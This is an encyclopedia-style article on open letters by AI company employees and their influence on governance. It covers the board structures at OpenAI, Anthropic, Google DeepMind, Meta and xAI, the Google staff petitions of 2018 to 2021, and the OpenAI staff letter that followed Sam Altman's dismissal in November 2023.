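# Open letters by AI company employees, and their effect on governance and leadership disputes

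## How AI companies are governed and why staff letters carry weight

An open letter is a published text that several people sign, by name or anonymously, and address to a company, a government or a court. Since 2018, current and former employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have used such letters, along with petitions, court briefs and public resignation statements, to influence who runs the companies and what limits they operate under. Their subjects have included military contracts, the dismissal of a chief executive, secrecy agreements and the pace of AI research. Most of the letters concern a few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

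Employees do not usually appoint or dismiss a chief executive, so a staff letter can work only by getting someone else to act. Who that is varies a lot between companies.

### Who can dismiss the leaders

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors. As Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board selects and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages the employees. The AI companies differ mainly in who chooses the directors.

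At OpenAI a nonprofit chooses them. Under the structure that the company announced on 28 October 2025, its business belongs to OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation: a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held only 26% of the Group's equity at that date, slightly less than Microsoft. But special voting rights, which OpenAI describes in *Our structure*, allow the Foundation to appoint every director of the Group and to replace any of them at any time. (The power to appoint is exclusive and the power to remove is not, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's first restructuring plan.)

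The Group's directors could therefore dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and if they refused, the Foundation's directors could replace them. In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members. The OpenAI Foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026. A month later, *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, counted eleven Foundation directors. Nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, and the other two were Christiano and Zico Kolter. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the settlement protects the nonprofit's control better than earlier proposals did, but she doubts that directors who sit on both boards can easily ignore the prospect of profit.

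Model releases go through a different process, in which the chief executive or his delegate judges whether the model is safe enough. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, splits the choice of directors between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and they elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by the lawyers who advised on the design, describes a power that would grow over time. That power reached its full extent in 2026, when Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that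 holds a single share, called Class F. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The trustees cannot themselves dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the company's prospectus. They would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace those directors with others who would. It is hard to judge from outside how willing the trustees would be. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders helped select the first trustees. He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

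Anthropic's employees also have a small formal role in governance through Class E shares, which go to staff other than the founders, have no economic value and carry votes on a narrow set of matters. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that these shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, staff can help overrule the trustees only when the founders agree, and they have no similar power over the founders. The employee vote also depends on the founders staying, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 consecutive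 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Class E and Class F shares both lapse.

The other three companies have no comparable body between the leader and the owners. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's management can replace the division's head, Demis Hassabis, without a vote of any outside body. Google gave its founders extra voting power before it went public, and so did Facebook, now Meta. Facebook's super-voting shares went to several early holders at its 2012 listing, and control became more concentrated as early investors sold (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). Meta's board has the formal right to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chairman and chief executive, but he can replace the board because he is also the controlling shareholder.

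xAI goes further. It belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed its own shares in June 2026. SpaceX told investors that only holders of its class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk held about 94% of those shares and roughly 85% of all votes before the listing, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard scholar of corporate governance, told Wang and Binnie that such a provision is uncommon, because controlling shareholders usually leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to change its members.

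Staff at xAI or Meta who object to their leader therefore have nobody above him to appeal to inside the company. They can try to persuade him or turn to legislators, courts and the press. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can appeal to directors who may lawfully put a public purpose ahead of profit. This is more a permission than a duty, though, because the directors of a public benefit corporation decide for themselves how to weigh competing interests, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out.

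Legal authority does not always decide the outcome of a leadership dispute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it then had an undisputed right to do, but reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. A board that removes a chief executive still needs a company for the next one to run, and much of an AI developer's value is in what its researchers know how to do. This dependence on staff is the main reason a letter from employees can have more influence than their legal position would suggest.

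### Kinds of letter

What a staff letter can achieve depends on who it is addressed to. A board can replace a chief executive. Executives can cancel a contract or change a policy, which is what Google employees wanted when they wrote to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, in 2018 about military work. Lawmakers can bind every company at once, which matters because executives often respond to calls for restraint by saying that a less careful rival would take the lead. Courts receive staff views mostly through amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people who are not parties to the case, and judges are free to disregard them. Staff who address a letter to the public hope that reporters, customers or voters will press those who can make the decision.

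A letter's weight also depends on who signs it. Current employees can withhold their work, and they risk their jobs by signing. Former employees lack that leverage, but they can often speak more freely because they can no longer be dismissed, subject to whatever they signed on leaving. Their knowledge of the company also goes out of date quickly, since models change every few months. Anonymous signatories avoid most of the risk but are less credible, because readers cannot check who they are or how close they were to the events. Organisers can partly address this by verifying signatories' employment privately and publishing the number verified.

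A letter's influence comes from the signers' threat to quit, their inside knowledge or their reputation, and which of these works depends on who receives the letter. A threat to quit can alarm a board but gives a legislator little reason to vote for a bill. Inside knowledge is most useful to outsiders such as judges and lawmakers, who cannot see how a company tests its models, and least useful to executives, who already have it. A famous scientist's signature attracts newspaper coverage regardless of how much the scientist knows about the company.

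### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, organisation or state gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it through complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. Exit is impersonal, so managers who see resignations or falling sales have to guess the reason. People who use voice give their reasons, but doing so takes effort and managers may ignore them.

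Hirschman also argued that exit and voice affect each other. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and their complaints might have brought improvement. Yet voice is easy to dismiss when people have no way to leave. Loyalty, by which he meant an attachment to the organisation, keeps people in place long enough for voice to have a chance. It also gives their threat to leave more weight, since managers know that a loyal member would not make it lightly.

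Some departures from AI companies have been nearly pure exit. Anthropic's seven founders quit OpenAI in 2020, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts, and built a competitor. A petition that mentions no consequence is pure voice. The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 combined the two, since its signatories demanded that the board resign and warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. The threat gave the board a reason to meet the demand. The board also knew what it had to do to keep the staff, which it would not have learned from separate resignations.

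Hirschman's scheme does not specify what people are loyal to. An employee of an AI company may feel attached to its stated mission, its chief executive, her colleagues or the value of her shares, and these loyalties can conflict in a leadership dispute. A large number of signatures does not show which attachment led people to sign.

### What strengthens employees and what restrains them

An employee's threat to leave is credible when they have somewhere to go and the company cannot easily replace them. Few people have trained a frontier model, and the companies that build them compete for the same researchers. Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety work in May 2024, publicly criticised the company's priorities, and announced a move to Anthropic later that month, as TIME reported in *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Administrators and content reviewers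 who sign the same letter as researchers are easier to replace and generally have less bargaining power.

Pay shows how much these companies value such staff, and much of it comes as shares. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of current and former employees with at least two years at the company, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anyone who reached the limit by selling the full 20% held about $10 million in shares. That figure is accumulated equity, not annual salary, and the offer was not limited to researchers. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion. At the November 2026 offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or about 24 times as much, counting all shares it might have to issue. Each old share gained less than that because the company issued new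 shares in between.

Wealth on this scale makes it easier for some employees to leave and harder for others. An employee who has already sold some shares can afford to resign. One whose shares have not yet vested, meaning that she must stay longer before she owns them, loses them if she resigns or is dismissed. Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because staff can usually sell only in a tender offer, which the company arranges on terms it sets. A stock market listing eventually makes staff less dependent on the company to sell their shares. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI may not list before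 2027, so its staff still depend on sales that the company approves.

Equity also affects which letters people will sign. TIME noted that the OpenAI employees who pressed for Altman's return held valuable shares, and that his dismissal had put the company's valuation of more than $80 billion in doubt, so their demand matched their financial interest. Staff who ask their employer to delay a product or give up a contract are acting against that interest, and one would expect fewer of them to sign even if they felt just as strongly.

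Contracts also restrain employees. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. A former engineer who believes her company releases models before testing them properly may publish that opinion if she has signed only a non-disclosure agreement, but not the internal test results behind it. If she has also signed a non-disparagement clause, publishing the opinion itself may be a breach. Non-disclosure agreements therefore tend to produce strongly worded letters with little evidence, while non-disparagement clauses can keep people from signing at all.

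Most employees in the United States work at will, so their employer may dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. The law forbids retaliation for certain reports of wrongdoing and for joint action over pay and working conditions. A letter about the dangers of a future model, or about a customer's use of the product, may fall outside both protections.

### Three questions for each episode

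Judging whether a letter's demand was met requires comparing the text that people signed with what the company, legislature or court then did. Leaders often respond with a meeting, a statement of principles or a partial concession, and both sides may later describe that as agreement.

The hardest question to answer is whether a letter's demand would have been met without the letter, because staff seldom act alone. Microsoft and venture capital investors also pressed for Altman's return in 2023, so his reinstatement alone doesn't show what the employees' signatures contributed. Better evidence comes from the timing of events, from what decision-makers said in private or under oath, and from similar disputes in which staff kept quiet.

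People who sign an open letter may lose their job or unvested shares, face a legal dispute, or get a reputation for disloyalty, though some risk almost nothing. A reader can infer more from the signatures of people with a lot to lose, because they have more reason to be sure of what they sign.

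## Staff petitions at Google, 2018 to 2021

Organising among technology workers picked up in 2018, and *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats Google as the most prominent example. Between 2018 and 2021, Google employees petitioned against a military contract, a censored search engine, an appointment to an ethics council and the departure of a colleague. Management gave up the contract, the search engine and the council, but did not bring the colleague back.

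### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to help analysts find people, vehicles and buildings in video from military drones. Google joined it in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal, without announcing it. Many employees first heard of the work in late February 2018, shortly before Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it.

Staff then wrote Sundar Pichai a letter that became public on 4 April. They demanded that Google cancel the project immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints both demands in full. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that the military could easily use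 it for those purposes after delivery. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder for the company to compete for talent.

More than 3,100 employees had signed the letter by the time The New York Times reported on it, and more than 4,000 had signed by the start of June, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). About a dozen also resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Many of those who left wrote down their reasons, which colleagues shared in an internal document. Hirschman thought that managers usually have to guess why people leave, but managers at Google could read the reasons. More than 700 academics signed a letter backing the employees.

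Management at first defended the contract, and Greene told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. On 31 May, The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted emails in which Google's defence sales team put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. The next day, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019 and would not seek another. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to OSnews's summary of a Gizmodo report.

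A week later Google published its AI Principles. In the original text, Google set out seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
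- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google met neither of the staff's demands in full. It refused to cancel the contract early and told its cloud customers that it "honors its contracts". The signatories had wanted it to renounce all warfare technology. It renounced weapons, but said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The principles might not have ruled out Maven itself. The software labelled images for human analysts, so Google could have argued that injuring people was not the software's principal purpose.

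Google's withdrawal from Maven was also incomplete. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers (The Intercept, 2019). Google had gone further in October 2018, when it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. It removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

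### Dragonfly

Dragonfly was Google's plan for a search engine in China that would leave out material the government considered sensitive, such as information about dissidents and peaceful protest. The Intercept revealed it in August 2018, two months after Google published its AI principles.

About 1,400 employees signed a letter that month asking for a say in how Google made such decisions, but they did not ask it to cancel Dragonfly. They wanted more transparency and an ombudsman to assess the "urgent moral and ethical issues" (The Intercept, 2018). Google had decided on Dragonfly in secret and continued it after publishing the AI Principles, and the signatories concluded that the principles "alone are not enough" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). Two employees who circulated the letter complained, in an email cited by Belfield, that protesting against one project after another amounted to "unsustainable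 ethics whack-a-mole".

Management responded by closing off access to documents about the project. After someone leaked the proceedings of a staff meeting, it also stopped remote employees from watching such meetings on their own computers. Pichai said publicly that the plans were at a very early stage.

On 27 November a group of employees published a second letter, this time asking Google to drop Dragonfly altogether. More than 240 had signed when The Intercept (2018) reported it that day, as protesters gathered in eight cities. The count was much lower than in August, partly because it was taken on the letter's first day. Signing a public letter was also riskier for staff.

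In December Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans "right now" to launch the search engine. A week later The Intercept reported that the project had "effectively ended", in *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018). Engineers had been testing their designs on real search queries from people in China. After members of its privacy team objected, Google shut down the system that analysed the queries and moved several groups of engineers to other work.

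The privacy team's objection therefore did more immediate damage to Dragonfly than either letter, because it took away data the engineers were using. Boing Boing's *Internal sources say googler uprising has killed Google's plans* (2018) relayed a broader explanation from two people familiar with the project, who said that leaks and the reaction to them, inside and outside Google, had forced executives to shelve it. The August letter contributed to the outside reaction. When Human Rights Watch (2018) wrote to Pichai later that month, it cited the letter as evidence that some employees found Google's ethical processes inadequate.

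### The ethics council

In late March 2019 Google announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on ethical problems in AI. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had opposed legal protections for LGBTQ people.

On 1 April 2019, a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published a petition to remove Kay Coles James from Google's AI ethics council. Google had defended her appointment as a way to bring "diversity of thought" to the council. The petitioners replied that appointing her implied that her views deserved a place in the company's decisions (Boing Boing, 2019). More than 1,000 employees had signed by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). A later copy, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from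 Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), attributes the petition to 2,476 employees.

Google dissolved the whole council within days. This removed James, as the petitioners had asked, but it also meant losing any outside scrutiny that the other members might have provided.

The council was in trouble before the petition. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had announced on 30 March that he would not take his seat. MIT Technology Review reported anger over another member's links to military drones, but described the objections to James as the strongest. The petition therefore probably hastened the end of a council that might have struggled anyway. Google also lost little by ending it, because the council could only give advice and had not yet done any work.

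### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 managers told her to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She criticised them in an email to an internal list for women and their allies in the company's AI research division, and on 2 December she announced that she no longer worked at Google.

Google said that the paper had gone out for publication before internal reviewers had commented on it. Gebru then set conditions for staying and said that otherwise she would work on a plan to leave. A senior manager replied that Google could not meet the conditions and accepted her resignation, according to Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert*. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her for the email, in which she had complained about its treatment of women and people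 of colour. The two accounts differ mainly over whether a conditional offer to leave counts as a resignation. This mattered because dismissal would have meant that Google had punished a researcher for criticising it.

Gebru's supporters published an open letter the following day. By the morning of 4 December, more than 1,400 people had signed, nearly 600 of them from Google (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). Gizmodo later counted more than 1,500 employees and about 2,000 supporters from universities, industry and civil society. The signatories asked for public accountability over Gebru's treatment, a firm commitment to academic freedom and clear rules for Google's review of its researchers' papers. A campaign group, No Tech For Tyrants, took up these demands and asked job candidates to boycott Google's recruiters.

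In mid-December, some of Google's AI researchers sent management another list of demands, calling for new policies and leadership changes. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reported that the researchers wanted Megan Kacholia, a vice president, removed from their reporting line. This was closer to a leadership dispute than the earlier episodes were.

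In February 2021 Google put another vice president, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI research, which partly met the researchers' demand. Gebru did not return. That month Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru and publicly defended her. Google said Mitchell had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents out of the company.

### Why the results differed

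In these four cases, employees found it easier to stop a project or a council than to reverse a decision about a person. One plausible reason is that Google could let a contract lapse without admitting fault, whereas reinstating Gebru would have meant overruling the executives who had just parted with her.

Other protests from the same period fit the pattern less well. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. Belfield credits them with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, a term of employment that had kept their complaints out of court. Google did give way on an employment matter, then, when a much larger group stopped work and asked for a new general rule. Protests over customer contracts did not always succeed, either. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce also wrote open letters in 2018, mostly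 about work for American immigration agencies, and Belfield counted those disputes as unresolved.

Press coverage helps explain why Google gave way at all. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues in September 2017 that the Maven contract would be "red meat to the media", months before anyone petitioned against it. But reporters followed the Gebru dispute just as closely, so coverage can't explain the different result. The effect of the press is also hard to separate from the effect of the staff, since much of the reporting on Maven and Dragonfly relied on employees who leaked documents or described meetings.

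Google could also afford to lose the Maven contract. Its $15 million value was trivial for the company, although sales staff hoped it would lead to far larger contracts. Dragonfly is harder to explain this way, because it offered a route back into the Chinese search market. If money had decided these disputes, Gebru's supporters should have had the easiest task, since paying one researcher's salary would have made almost no difference to Google's finances.

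Belfield attributes the successes to the workers' bargaining power and shared culture. Few people had the skills AI companies needed, and a company could not keep its projects going with only a few staff. Consumer businesses such as Google were also more vulnerable to bad publicity than firms with a few large clients. AI workers attended the same conferences and broadly agreed on what they objected to. Many were willing to leave. In a small British survey he cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Weak unions and non-disclosure agreements made it harder for employees to succeed.

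In his paper, he surveyed prominent cases and supplemented them with anonymous interviews, but he did not systematically compare successful and failed protests. The paper also predates Gebru's departure, though his argument fits that case well. Maven and Dragonfly needed engineers, and the council needed members, so people could obstruct all three by refusing to take part. Once Google had ended Gebru's employment, it needed nobody's cooperation to keep her out. Her colleagues could have hurt the company only by leaving in large numbers, and most stayed.

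Belfield expected employees' leverage to weaken if universities trained enough new specialists to make existing ones replaceable, or if newcomers did not share the older researchers' outlook. He also noted that organisers relied on the company's mailing lists and chat rooms. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune in 2026 that management responded to that protest by closing many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network, and that employees now find it harder to organise.

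## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI signed a letter about who should run the company. The board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November. The letter followed on Monday, and by Wednesday he was chief executive again. The Google petitions, by contrast, concerned particular projects and people, and only a small share of Google's very large workforce signed them.

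At that time a single nonprofit board of six members controlled all of OpenAI. Altman sat on it with two other co-founders: Greg Brockman, the board's chair and the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, so a majority was now four votes. The bylaws allowed a majority to remove any director without warning.

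### The dismissal

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said removing him had not seemed feasible until departures from the board left a majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman. He took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever used a disappearing email and did not send the memo to Altman, because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away.

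Around noon in San Francisco on 17 November, the board told Altman of its decision by video call and then announced it. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, adding that he would keep his job at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

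The directors then met the executive team, who warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would contradict its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work) benefits all humanity. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange in his deposition and recalled that she had put it even more directly. Her remark was a defensible reading of the directors' duties, since they were responsible for the mission, not the survival of the business. Employees found it alarming and quoted it in their letter three days later.

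### The weekend

On Saturday night most employees, including Murati, publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman. The newsletter SemiAnalysis called it "the night of a hundred hearts". Meanwhile, Altman was at his home in San Francisco, planning his return to OpenAI with help from communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky.

The board discussed reinstating Altman, and press reports said that it had agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal. It also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had proposed the merger, that he opposed it, and that the other directors were much more supportive. The merger talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

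Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire him. That night the board replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and had committed up to $13 billion. It said it would also hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

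### The letter and its signatories

The employees' letter appeared on Monday 20 November. The employees wrote that the directors had shown they were incapable of overseeing OpenAI, and that they themselves might resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. They would do so "imminently" unless all current directors resigned, after appointing two new lead independent directors and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces these demands. The employees suggested two possible directors: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and one of the three directors who had left OpenAI's board that year.

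Much of the letter was about the board's handling of the dismissal. The signatories complained that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days, while the company's leaders were still looking for a solution everyone could accept, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The signatories did not try to show that Altman had been honest with the board.

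Early reports, such as Gulf News's, put the number of signatures at about 500 out of 770 employees. By the end of Monday it was 747, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which cited people with direct knowledge. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported at least 725 the next day. The exact total is uncertain, but it was between 94% and 97% of the staff.

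Murati and Sutskever both signed. On the same morning, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The letter called for every director to resign, so he was also asking for his own resignation.

Sutskever's signature mattered mainly because of his role in the dismissal and his position at OpenAI, though the three other remaining directors could still outvote him. The six-member board had needed his vote to dismiss Altman, since Altman and Brockman would hardly have voted to do so. He had also assembled the evidence and defended the decision at a staff meeting on the day of the dismissal. He was the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, so once he changed sides the board had nobody inside the company to argue its case. Employees who shared his concerns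 about safety, and who might have trusted his judgement of Altman, now had less reason to refuse to sign.

Sutskever explained his reversal in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, as quoted by CTech. He did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

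### The settlement

The letter did not immediately change the board's position. On Monday evening the three remaining directors were still refusing to resign and were prepared to find out whether employees would really leave, a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times. They settled the following night after further talks, with Nadella as a mediator.

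| What the signatories demanded | What happened |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chairman and the economist Lawrence Summers joined; Hurd did not |
| Altman reinstated | He returned as chief executive on 22 November, without a seat on the board |
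| Brockman reinstated | He returned to the company, but not to the board |

D'Angelo's position was the clearest departure from the letter's demands. He had voted to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo was most likely the one who had asked him for the memo, yet D'Angelo became one of three people overseeing Altman. The old board also got Altman to agree to an internal investigation of his conduct. The directors could still bargain despite facing the loss of nearly their entire staff, perhaps because Altman and the investors also wanted to keep the staff from leaving.

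Most of the concessions the old board had won were temporary. On 30 November Taylor (2023) called his own role transitional and said he planned to step away once certain tasks were complete. In March 2024 he announced that WilmerHale, the law firm that ran the investigation, had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board at the same time, and three new directors joined. OpenAI published no written report of the investigation, although many employees and executives had expected one, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence in Sutskever's memo. The finding also leaves open whether Altman's conduct would have justified removal, even if it did not require it.

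### Why the threat was credible

The employees who threatened to resign said they might join Microsoft, which had publicly offered to hire them and, they wrote, had assured them that it had positions for everyone. They could keep working with the same colleagues under the same leaders. Those who disliked Microsoft had other options. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI start-up Inflection invited them to join him.

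The board had nobody to replace the signatories. If all 747 had left, 23 people would have remained to run ChatGPT and train new models. The proposed merger with Anthropic might have supplied managers and researchers, but it had fallen through before the letter appeared.

Microsoft's offer also weakened the argument Toner had made to the executives. A director might accept the end of OpenAI if that slowed or stopped dangerous research, but staff who moved to Microsoft would continue the same research in an ordinary corporation, where a nonprofit board would have no say over it. Someone who cared only about OpenAI's mission could reasonably conclude that giving in was the less bad option. None of the three directors is on record as having reasoned this way, so this is only a possible explanation of why they settled.

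It is unclear whether employees would have carried out their threat to leave for Microsoft. Business Insider, as relayed by Wccftech, reported that several current and former employees called the plan a bluff meant to get Altman back. Employees who moved would have lost their OpenAI shares and other benefits. The signatories also wrote only that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit them to leaving. But the board could not tell how many were bluffing, and rebuilding the company would have been very difficult even if only half the signatories had left.

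### How signing can accelerate

The rise from 500 to about 750 signatures in a day does not show that all the signatories reached the same opinion independently. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how such growth can happen by supposing that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero acts without waiting for anyone, while someone with a threshold of five joins only after five others have acted.

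Suppose ten colleagues are deciding whether to sign a letter. One will sign whatever the others do. Two will sign once there is one signature, one will sign once there are two, and three will sign once there are three. The last three need five, six and seven signatures. After the first person signs, the two who needed one signature join, which brings the total to three. The four who needed two or three signatures then sign, which brings the total to seven. That is enough for the last three, so all ten sign.

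If the two people who needed one signature each need two instead, the first person signs and nobody follows. The letter then has one signature instead of ten, although the opinions in the group are almost the same as before. Granovetter concluded that one cannot infer what the members of a group want from what the group does.

Applying the model to OpenAI is an interpretation, since nobody measured the employees' thresholds, but it fits several of the events. Senior researchers resigned on Friday without waiting for anyone. On Saturday most of the staff showed their support in public, so each employee could see how many colleagues might sign. Microsoft's offer on Sunday made signing less risky and probably lowered everyone's threshold at once. On Monday Murati's and Sutskever's signatures may have influenced colleagues more than two ordinary ones would have. But the count may also have grown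 simply because some employees heard about the letter later than the first signatories, even if they were just as committed. News of Sutskever's signature was out before eight in the morning in San Francisco, when some employees may not yet have seen the letter.

If the model is broadly right, the letter's near-unanimity overstates how much employees agreed with it, and the first hundred signatures are better evidence of what people believed than the last hundred.

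### Why people signed

Many employees were loyal to Altman or to the colleagues who supported him. The best evidence is that the researchers who resigned on Friday did so before Microsoft had offered them jobs. But loyalty cannot explain every signature, because Murati and Sutskever both signed for Altman's return even though they believed he had misled people. Murati had supplied much of the evidence for the memo. In recorded testimony played at the 2026 trial, she said that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

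The board's silence probably mattered more. Employees learned that the chief executive who had led the company through very fast growth was gone, and the stated reason was one sentence long. The directors did not explain themselves even internally, and the decision became harder still to understand when an internal memo ruled out "malfeasance". Others offered their own explanations. According to McCauley's deposition, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

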